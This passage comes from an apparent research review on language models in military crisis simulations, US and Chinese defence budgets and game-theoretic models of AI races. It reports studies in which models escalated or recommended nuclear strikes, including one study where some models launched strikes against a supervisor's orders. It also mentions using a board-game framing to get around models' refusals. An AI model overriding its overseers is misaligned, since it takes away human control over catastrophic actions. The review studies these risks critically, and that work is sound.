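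The benchmark has no human answers, so it cannot show whether 8 or 23 per cent is more than an expert would recommend. Its fixed options also leave out much of diplomacy. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all the topics, they mostly used it to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them, as human advisers often would.

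### Asking in Japanese

Rian Touchent, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, tested whether the language of a prompt changes a model's decision. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a board game between two fictional countries, Alpha and Beta, in which only Alpha had nuclear weapons. Nine models each advised Alpha on its final move, after nine rounds with a fixed history. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory and Beta could not retaliate, so Alpha had no reason under the rules to hold back. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent used prompts in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, and ran each combination of model, language and situation 30 times.

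When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. But when Alpha would otherwise lose, the rate was 97 per cent in English and 90 per cent in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese when Alpha was winning, but it launched every time in French and Portuguese. Five models launched in most runs whatever the language. GPT-5.2's rate, for example, never fell below 93 per cent.

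A second test, using the situation in which Alpha was winning, gave Claude Sonnet an English prompt with an instruction to reason in a particular language. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. Translating the prompt while keeping the reasoning in English made much less difference. The test also showed that such results are fragile. Without the instruction to reason in English, the same English prompt had produced launches in only 40 per cent of runs, so adding an instruction with no strategic content more than doubled the rate.

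Touchent suggests that Japanese text carries more of the memory of the atomic bombings. That could be true, but the models never mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki, and outsiders cannot inspect their training data. The launch rates are also poor estimates of what a model would advise outside a game, because the board game was used partly to get around some models' refusals to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. The experiment is more useful as a warning against testing a military system in only one language. It did not include Chinese or Russian, so it does not show how models would advise officials who work in those languages.

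### The 2024 study and what later models did

Much of this research responds to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each run of that experiment, copies of one model played eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three situations (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times. They scored every action for escalation, from –2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear strike.

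All five models escalated early, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. Their military capacity rose in every situation, even though they could have disarmed. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 made no nuclear attacks, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 chose them for about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions. GPT-4-Base chose them about 7 per cent of the time and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." This model was GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Rivera and colleagues say that it did not represent the models companies release, but that users can sometimes undo safety training.

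In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of the experiment to see whether users could make a model escalate less. They used the neutral start and one small model, Mistral-7B, with ten runs for each setting. Reducing the randomness of its output almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Prompting it to consider de-escalation before each move cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

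Their fixes are easy to apply, and any military that uses these models should try them. But the model still escalated over the two weeks, and a test of one small model is weak evidence about the much larger ones that governments buy. If fewer than 50 extra words can make a model escalate much less, a careless or aggressive user may also be able to make it more dangerous just as easily.

The problem persisted in newer models, including some that reason at length before they answer. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. In the study's simulations, models took catastrophic actions without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

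It is still hard to tell whether models are becoming more or less dangerous in a crisis. GPT-4 never used nuclear weapons in the 2024 study. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in most of Payne's games but rarely recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. These results may reflect differences between the tests more than between the models. To find a trend, researchers would have to run the same game on each new generation of models.

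### Human experts in the same crisis

A model's choices mean little unless we know what people would do in its place. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 people with backgrounds in national security, government or academia and divided them into 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where many small Chinese militia boats faced an American carrier group. They first recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI weapon. After learning that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, they had to decide what to do next. None of the 21 possible actions was nuclear.

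GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same crisis by simulating whole teams of experts, with 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were not more accurate substitutes for people. GPT-4 and GPT-4o let the AI weapon select targets automatically more often than the experts did, but all three models also ordered the ship to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did.

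The results of this study are more mixed than Payne suggests when he describes it as finding the models significantly more aggressive than the experts. Simulating a discussion before deciding made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more aggressive, which brought them closer to the experts' level. Of the expert teams that de-escalated in the first round, 65 per cent chose aggressive actions in the second, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4 and about 85 per cent for the other two models.

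The larger difference was in how they reached decisions. The experts argued, while the simulated team members made short statements and almost always agreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what the team chose. GPT-3.5 also became more likely to fire on the Chinese boats when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though these were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. The models tested are now old, and the discussions had already improved between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so newer models may well argue more convincingly.

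*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines machines that act on the battlefield, rather than machines that play or advise leaders as in the studies above. It describes a wargame, set in a future East Asian crisis, in which people commanded forces with many autonomous systems. The players varied how much freedom these systems had to act, partly to signal resolve. The speed of the systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. This is only weak support for Scharre's worry about an arms race in speed, because it comes from a single game in which the players had to imagine how the future systems would behave.

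### From a model's answer to a leader's decision

No state is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of that decision. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. A model in a simulation also has no life to lose, no population to protect and no memory of an earlier war. The rate at which models launch nuclear weapons in simulations is therefore not the probability that a real government would do so.

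The simulations matter more for advice, where models can cause problems even if people keep control of the weapons. Elbaum and Panter describe an officer at US European Command who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The commander who receives the list may not know that wording the request differently, or just repeating it, could have added or removed a nuclear threat. An officer who used a model to simulate a staff debate might also hear much less disagreement than a real staff would express.

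In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how readily about 9,000 adults in nine countries followed advice from AI. The participants tried to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly too reluctant to accept its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, and the bias levelled off among people who knew more. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introduction to AI could make them trust it too much.

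Soldiers may do better than the public, though. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares members of the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. The military group judged AI more accurately and showed less automation bias, which suggests that training in decision-making helps. This is the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and it weakens the assumption that an officer will approve whatever an AI recommends. But a president with a few minutes to decide may have no such training, and careful operators cannot fully protect a military whose senior commanders have adopted a flawed system.

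None of these experiments compared how far crisis teams escalated when some had advice from a language model and others did not. Jensen and colleagues call for research on whether models' tendencies change people's decisions, and *What is Human in Judgment?* proposes laboratory experiments with teams instead of individuals.

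## Military budgets as a test of whether an arms race exists

Whether states are in an arms race depends partly on their military spending, which is easier to observe than how leaders would behave in a crisis. Wallace's definition requires two comparable rivals to each increase military spending abnormally fast because of the other. Budgets are public enough to check some of this, though more so in the United States than in China.

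### From 0.7 per cent to 7 per cent

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre used an estimate by Bloomberg Government, a research service, that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI-related research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of a budget of more than $700 billion. Military spending grew by more than 10 per cent a year in Wallace's arms races, and Scharre concluded that spending on military AI was far too small to count as an arms race. AI's small share of the budget limits how much it can add to the budget's growth. Doubling AI research spending the next year would, by itself, have raised the whole budget by only about 0.7 per cent.

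For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, asks for $1,450 billion in total in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Of this, $102.5 billion, or about 7 per cent, is for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". This is ten times the share that Scharre cited and about twenty times the sum. The Pentagon's 2026 budget was roughly $1,009 billion, so $102.5 billion of new money would by itself raise the total by about 10 per cent, which is Wallace's threshold before allowing for inflation.

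However, the two shares measure different things. Bloomberg counted research, while the new category also includes weapons, buildings and supplies.

| What the money is for | $ billion | Share of the whole request |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and other computing infrastructure | 46.0 | 3.2% |
| Buying drones and other uncrewed vehicles | 16.9 | 1.2% |
| Defences against enemy drones | 14.4 | 1.0% |
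| Supplying drone forces in wartime | 13.5 | 0.9% |
| Systems that let drones work together | 4.5 | 0.3% |
| Training and staff for drone forces | 4.3 | 0.3% |
| "AI-Enabled Deterrence" (classified) | 2.4 | 0.2% |
| AI projects for cyber operations, intelligence, manufacturing and maintenance | 0.5 | under 0.1% |

Much of this is not AI in any useful sense. An interceptor that shoots down drones may contain no AI, and a leased supply depot contains none. A strict count might include only the systems that let drones work together, the classified programme and the AI projects, which together come to $7.4 billion, or 0.5 per cent of the request. That is a smaller share than in 2020, but it understates the spending because it leaves out the data centres that AI models need and other AI work in the regular budget. The share for 2027 could therefore be from 0.5 per cent to 7 per cent or more, depending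 on what counts as military AI.

The most striking increase is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that tests drones and the software that coordinates them. Its budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, about 242 times as much as the year before. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* puts the increase at 24,070 per cent.

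The real increase in spending on drones would be smaller. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" all of the department's work on uncrewed systems, so some of the money probably replaces spending that used to appear elsewhere in the budget. The Pentagon also describes $53.6 billion of the request as a multi-year investment. Spread evenly over five years, that would be $10.7 billion a year, still 47 times what the group received in 2026.

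### What Congress has enacted

Only $1 billion of DAWG's money is in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion is in a separate $350 billion package, which also contains the rest of the $102.5 billion. The administration wants to pass the package through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve spending with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Republicans could have passed it without any Democratic votes, but they had not done so by early December 2026.

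CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* reports that the plan shrank in July, when the House adopted a budget resolution, the first step in reconciliation, with only $60 billion for defence. The Senate did not vote on a resolution before the November elections, according to Mesa's *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (2026). After the elections, Trump urged Republican senators to pass the full $350 billion before Democrats take control of Congress in January. On 18 November their leader, John Thune, said it was still uncertain whether they had the votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"* (2026).

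Congress had not finished the regular defence bill either. It passed a stopgap law to keep the government open into December, and the House's *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend that law to 19 March 2027. The amendment includes full-year funding for military construction but not for the rest of the Pentagon. Under a stopgap law, the Pentagon generally cannot start new programmes or increase production.

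Congress may still provide some of the drone money through the regular budget. According to *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its draft bill, the bill would move nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular budget and add $3 billion for DAWG's work. With the $1 billion already in the regular request, the group would get about $4 billion, which is 18 times its 2026 budget but only 7 per cent of what the administration wanted.

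The Pentagon is reorganising its drone forces without waiting for the money. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Creating such a command requires a law, but according to the memo Hegseth can delegate some of his existing powers if Congress does not pass one. The Pentagon has also begun creating career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare. These changes would cost far less than $54 billion, but may matter as much to how soon American forces can use AI well.

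### How fast American spending is growing

Wallace measured growth in all military spending, not just spending on one technology. According to Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026), the regular request for 2027 is about $1,100 billion, which is $91 billion more than the Pentagon's total for 2026, and that total included about $152 billion from an earlier reconciliation law. The 2026 total was therefore about $1,009 billion, and the table compares it with three possible outcomes for 2027. The last column assumes 3 per cent inflation because Wallace's thresholds are for growth after inflation.

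| Outcome for 2027 | Total ($ billion) | Growth | Growth after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular budget and the full $350 billion | 1,450 | 44% | 40% |
| Regular budget and $60 billion | 1,160 | 15% | 12% |
| Regular budget alone | 1,100 | 9% | 6% |

The full request would increase spending by far more than the 20 to 25 per cent growth in Wallace's fastest arms races. The regular budget alone would grow slightly faster than his historical norm of 4 to 5 per cent, but too slowly to meet the test. Whether American spending meets the test therefore depends largely on a vote that the Senate has not yet held.

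Even the full request might not show an arms race, because Wallace fitted a smooth curve to several years of spending. One large jump followed by flat budgets would affect that curve much less than sustained annual growth of 20 per cent. Breaking Defense suggests that 2027 could be a one-year surge, although the administration expects regular budgets to stay above $1 trillion. Wallace also measured what states spent, whereas these figures are what Congress allows the Pentagon to spend, and the two can differ greatly. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon had committed only half the money from the earlier reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it.

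The committee also calculates that its bill would come to 3.22 per cent of American GDP, well below the Cold War average. This doesn't affect Wallace's test, because a country can run an arms race without straining its economy. But it does mean that the current build-up is a much smaller burden than most people have in mind when they compare it with the Cold War.

### What is known about Chinese spending

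An arms race would also require China's military spending to grow abnormally fast. The Chinese government announced a 7.2 per cent increase in its defence budget in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Inflation in China was close to zero in those years, so most of this was real growth. At this rate, the budget would double in ten years. This growth is faster than Wallace's norm but slower than the growth in the arms races he identified.

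China's official military budget leaves out some costs, including part of the spending on research. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated China's total for 2024 at about $314 billion, roughly a third above the official figure, and some American estimates are much higher. The level of spending is therefore more uncertain than its growth. If the omitted spending stays at about a third of the official budget, the total grows at the same rate as that budget. If China is moving new programmes into the omitted part, the total is growing faster than the official budget.

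Much less is known about what China's military spends on AI. In 2021 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated it at more than $1.6 billion a year, based on equipment contracts that the military had made public in 2020, which leave out secret purchases. The estimate also predates the boom in language models, and a figure for one year cannot show a trend. Comparing it with the American request for 2027 therefore does not establish that the United States is far ahead.

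The lack of data matters because an AI build-up could be very fast without affecting the total much. If China spent $1.6 billion on military AI in 2020 and increased this by 50 per cent every year, it would be spending about $18 billion by 2026, or 6 per cent of the institute's estimate of its total military spending for 2024. That total could keep growing at 7 per cent a year throughout, and Wallace's test would show nothing unusual. Scharre's 2021 finding was sound for military spending as a whole, but the same method could miss a race in one technology until it had become very expensive.

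American budgets are more open, though not completely. CSIS notes that public documents give little detail on what much of the $350 billion would buy, which makes it harder for Congress to oversee the spending. The lack of detail also makes it harder for Chinese officials to judge how much of the new money is for AI.

Wallace also required the rivals to be roughly comparable. Caffrey, in *Budget Brief*, expects the United States to spend more on defence in 2026 than the next seven countries combined. Dollar figures exaggerate its lead over China in military strength, because soldiers and many weapons cost less in China. Scharre thought the two countries were arguably roughly comparable, and that seems right for a war near China's coast, where the United States would have to fight far from home.

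### Rivalry, war and industrial policy

Rivalry with China is one cause of American spending on drones. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the Pentagon started DAWG's predecessor, the Replicator Initiative, in 2023 to counter China with large numbers of cheap drones. The Senate committee lists China first among the adversaries its bill should deter, followed by Russia, Iran and North Korea.

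According to Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), Hegseth presented the new command as a response to recent advances in drone warfare and AI targeting. He concluded from Ukraine that armed forces need a system built to adapt quickly. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that General Steven Marks told a conference in September that he worried about losing momentum if DAWG did not receive its money, and that he cited Ukraine and the war with Iran. An army that learns from recent wars is not necessarily responding to a rival's build-up, but it may still be preparing for that rival, so the two motives are hard to separate.

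The war with Iran explains much of the $47 billion for munitions in the package. American forces used up so many missiles and interceptors that the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, found "strategic inventory shortfalls", as Mesa reports. The war is a weaker explanation for the $46 billion of computing infrastructure. The White House sent Congress a separate request in June to cover some of the war's costs.

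The largest part of the package is industrial policy. It includes $113 billion for mines, factories, loans and other support for the defence industry, which is more than the whole category for AI and autonomy. The Pentagon's overview links this money to a "once-in-a-century revival of American industry". Another $36 billion is mostly for housing and other buildings, and includes vouchers for private schools. Wallace's test excludes growth that comes from domestic causes, which clearly covers repairs to barracks. Critical minerals, at almost $49 billion, are harder to classify. Supporting American mines creates jobs at home, but the United States also wants to depend less on minerals that China controls.

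Of the four conditions, the only one that is easy to accept is that the two countries' policies depend on each other. Their capabilities are arguably comparable. The United States has proposed abnormal growth in military spending but not enacted it, and China's official growth is below the threshold. Rivalry explains only part of the American request. By Wallace's test, there was still no arms race in December 2026. The figures for military AI alone are too poor to determine whether it meets the test.

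### What the label changes in practice

People who see a race have better evidence than they had in 2021. Charles Ferguson, an investor who expects AI weapons to require spending on the scale of the superpowers' nuclear programmes, could point to the $102.5 billion as a first step. The administration evidently thinks the technology is worth that much, whatever Congress decides. A test that requires several years of rapid growth in total spending can detect a race only after it is well under way.

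Ding and Scharre instead see states competing to adopt a general-purpose technology. The budget request also partly supports this view, because it includes money for the training, supply and computing that armed forces need to use AI. But adoption and an arms race can happen together. The same budget can pay for data centres that help with payroll and for thousands of attack drones that a rival feels it has to match.

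Officials have used the term "arms race" to argue for more money. Scharre quotes Michael Griffin, then a Pentagon under secretary, who in 2018 called for more investment in AI and said there might be an arms race, "but we're not yet in it". In 2020 Will Roper, who ran the US Air Force's acquisitions, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". People who accept this description are likely to see more spending as the natural response and a delay for testing as falling behind.

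The label also affects which remedies seem suitable. Limiting the number of weapons or the money spent on them is the obvious solution to a rapid build-up, but rules of conduct and better testing may help more with a security dilemma, even when budgets are growing slowly. Scharre gives the example of chemical weapons in the First World War, which Germany developed partly because it feared French progress with poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither side gained much. The harm came from the choice of weapon and did not depend on how fast total spending was growing.

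Scharre's main worry about the "arms race" label is that a military that believes it is in a race may field AI before testing it properly. The belief can have this effect even if it is wrong, and it can form before Congress acts on a budget request. Chinese officials can read a request for $54.6 billion as a sign of American intentions and speed up their own programmes, even if American forces never receive most of the money.

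## Mathematical models of safety in a race

Scharre worries that a military in a race will field AI before testing it properly. Economists and philosophers have used mathematical models to study the incentives that could lead to this. The competitors in these models choose how much safety to give up for speed. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor can gain by changing its own choice alone. Modellers can work out what follows from their assumptions and which assumption matters most, but they need other evidence to establish that real governments and companies are in the situation described, or that people choose as the equations predict. Researchers have tested the predictions about people's choices in laboratory experiments. Most of the models concern AGI or superintelligence, not the software that armies use now.

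### Enmity and the size of the lead

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.6, everyone faces a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

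A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Enmity, *e*, measures how bad a rival's success is for a team, which gets 1 − *e* when a rival succeeds. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The safety level *s* that the leader can afford depends on what the second team would do in response:

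1. To overtake, the second team must choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ. It then wins and gets almost *s* − Δ.
2. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the second team gets *s*(1 − *e*).
3. Overtaking does not pay as long as *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.
4. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

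With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6. The second team could win only with a safety level just under 0.3, and winning would be worth that same amount to it. Losing is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake. If enmity rises to 1, losing is worth nothing to the second team, and it would overtake for any chance of success. The leader then has to cut its safety to 0.3, where the second team can't get ahead even by dropping every precaution. The chance of disaster rises from 40 to 70 per cent without any change in either team's technology.

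This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's argument that safety depends on a large lead, since doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety until it reaches the maximum. But halving enmity has the same effect. The model takes the lead as given, so it leaves out any risks both sides run while trying to get ahead. It also makes the extreme prediction that two exactly level teams take no precautions, even at an enmity of 0.01, because the slightest advantage decides who wins.

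### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what the teams know. They draw each team's capability at random between zero and some maximum. When the maximum is high, capability matters more than skipping precautions. The table uses their formulas with a maximum of 1, at which the largest possible gap in capability equals the advantage a team gets from dropping all its precautions.

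| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous throughout this example. For a team that knows nothing about capabilities, taking more risk improves its chance of winning but makes disaster more likely if it does win. In a field of five it will probably lose anyway, so it gives less weight to a possible disaster from its own AI. An exception occurs when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat a large field.

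Surprisingly, teams take the most precautions when they know no team's capability, not even their own. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability (private information) or every team's (public information) depends on the other conditions. In the example, public information is safer at an enmity of 0.5. But with two teams, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 42 per cent with public information and 33 per cent with private information.

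This result is awkward for anyone who hopes that openness will calm the rivalry between the United States and China. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines how far it holds for states racing to field a dangerous military technology. In the paper's model, a small lead improves a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing victory. A race is decisive if small leads change that chance a lot, and decisive races are usually more dangerous in the model. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut more corners on safety. The second effect is stronger only when the race is highly decisive, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed. In a less decisive race, openness reduces the risk, much as Sarah Kreps suggested it might before AGI.

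*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds the option of waiting. Two states gradually learn more about a risky technology, and in each period they can deploy it or wait until they understand it better. A state that deploys early might, for example, rely on an AI adviser that misreads intelligence and recommends a pre-emptive strike. A trailing state with little hope of winning, or little hostility toward the leading state, does not use the risky version unless it catches up. A hostile state that is fairly close behind will use it despite the risk. Between bitter rivals, a moderate gap can therefore be more dangerous than a tie, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* a tie is the worst case.

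Their model also suggests that funding safety research can increase the total risk, because making a technology somewhat safer can lead a state to deploy a version it had considered too dangerous. Economists call this effect risk compensation, and another example is drivers going faster because they have better brakes. It occurs only if states were holding back in the first place, and beyond a certain point further safety improvements do reduce the risk.

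### Why companies race for a prize they would rather nobody won

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between companies developing AGI. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more companies, more of it goes to speed, and both the total speed and the risk of doom increase. The expected payoff from achieving AGI is positive below a critical number of companies and negative above it, but the companies race even when it is negative.

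An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose a company values a safe win at 1 and a catastrophe at −10, and that whoever builds AGI has a 20 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe. Building AGI is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10, or −1.2, so the company would prefer that nobody built it. But if its rivals are going to build it regardless, staying out is worth −2, because the company would still suffer any catastrophe and would have no chance of a safe win. Entering is therefore better, however small the company's chance of winning, as long as its entry adds little to the risk.

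In an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda summarizes the reason as "Because other firms are racing." Her co-author Bueno de Mesquita thinks this may explain why some AI leaders ask for regulation while they invest billions in development. A rule that binds everyone would remove the pressure on each company to sacrifice safety. This motive is coherent in the model, but a company might also want regulation to keep out smaller competitors, and both motives would produce the same public statements.

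Extra resources, such as more computing power, always bring AGI sooner in this model. They can reduce the risk of doom when there are fewer companies than the critical number, because each has room to spend on safety as well as speed, but they increase it when there are more. A limit on chips could therefore make a crowded race safer but a race between two or three companies more dangerous. Dziuda suggests reducing the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, and also sees merit in a cautious public AI project. Fewer companies would have more market power, however, which might worry a government for reasons unrelated to safety.

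### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much competition speeds up AI companies, and why. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three AI companies each choose what share of their computing power to use for making their AI more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and customers use the rest.

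A lab that arrives early has a better chance of winning commercial leadership. If it is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other, its chance is 55 per cent, compared with a third if all three are level. Going slower also helps, because safety knowledge builds up month by month and makes every later stage less dangerous. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy all three businesses.

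Gan then asks how large a reduction in danger would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. For a racing lab, the calculation goes as follows:

1. A month's delay costs it 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff, because money is worth less the later it comes.
2. Delay also costs it about 2.5 per cent because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. The total cost is 2.75 per cent.
3. The lab's caution protects its two rivals as well as itself, but it counts only its own third of the benefit. The reduction in danger therefore has to be three times as large as the cost, or about 8.3 per cent.

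The 2.5 per cent in the second step comes from the contest for the prize. The multiplication by three comes from the hazard externality, the part of the catastrophe risk from one competitor's speed that falls on the others. Neither applies under a common rule, a single limit that binds every competitor. All three labs slow down together, so none loses ground and each gets the whole benefit. A 0.25 per cent reduction in danger is then enough to justify another month. The figures in the table are Gan's own, except for the 37 months, which come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.

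| Situation | Reduction in danger needed for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but each lab counts all the danger it causes | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality, but no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

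Either force alone would leave the labs much slower than they are when racing. How much removing the contest reduces the risk depends on which force is removed first, because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the damage it does is also three times as responsive to the prize. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39 per cent of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65 per cent.

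The number of labs also has a large effect. Increasing it from two to four or five shortens the takeoff period from about 28 months to less than 15 and raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 81 per cent. This agrees with the result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, although Gan gives each new lab its own computing power instead of dividing a fixed amount among the labs.

The two papers differ more on how rivals respond when a single company slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly. If one lab cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This drop is 27 per cent of the reduction that the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. The response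 also depends on the size of the prize, and if the prize is small enough, the rivals may speed up when one lab slows slightly.

Gan finds one other way to reach the pace of the common rule, which is for every lab to publish its research findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and any danger from new research would come from a frontier they all shared. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that information can make a race more dangerous, but the two results are compatible because its teams learn who is ahead while keeping their technology to themselves. Real companies publish late and hold some research back, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. The idea is even less practical for military AI, since an army that published its methods would also help its enemy defeat them.

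### Audits without a speed limit

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Gan therefore treats it as a policy that might increase safety effort but leaves each lab free to choose its speed.

If the audits led every lab to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the racing labs would also raise their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, by taking computing power from customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 per cent.

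The audits might instead make safety research more productive. If it produced knowledge 25 per cent faster and the labs kept to their original pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But the labs would respond to the lower danger by going faster, which would raise the chance to 66 per cent and cancel about a quarter of the gain. This is another example of risk compensation, this time among companies.

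The reason is that audits do not change what a lab gains from arriving first. A lab that passes every audit can still improve its odds by speeding up, while its rivals bear most of the added risk. Making the accord's audits compulsory would not change this. But a fall from 75 to 54 per cent would be a great achievement if the numbers were real, so the model is not an argument against audits. It also leaves out the most direct way an audit could help, which is by finding a dangerous AI system in time to stop its release.

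Gan uses these numbers to describe a scenario and does not present them as estimates. The three companies, the 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest so that they choose that share. The model therefore calculates how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race, but doesn't predict that they will.

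The results change with the inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 per cent, and the contest accounts for 44 per cent of the gap on average, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. Below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest fits the assumed behaviour, because impatience and the externality alone would push labs past the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent, but those are not estimates for a takeoff at full speed.

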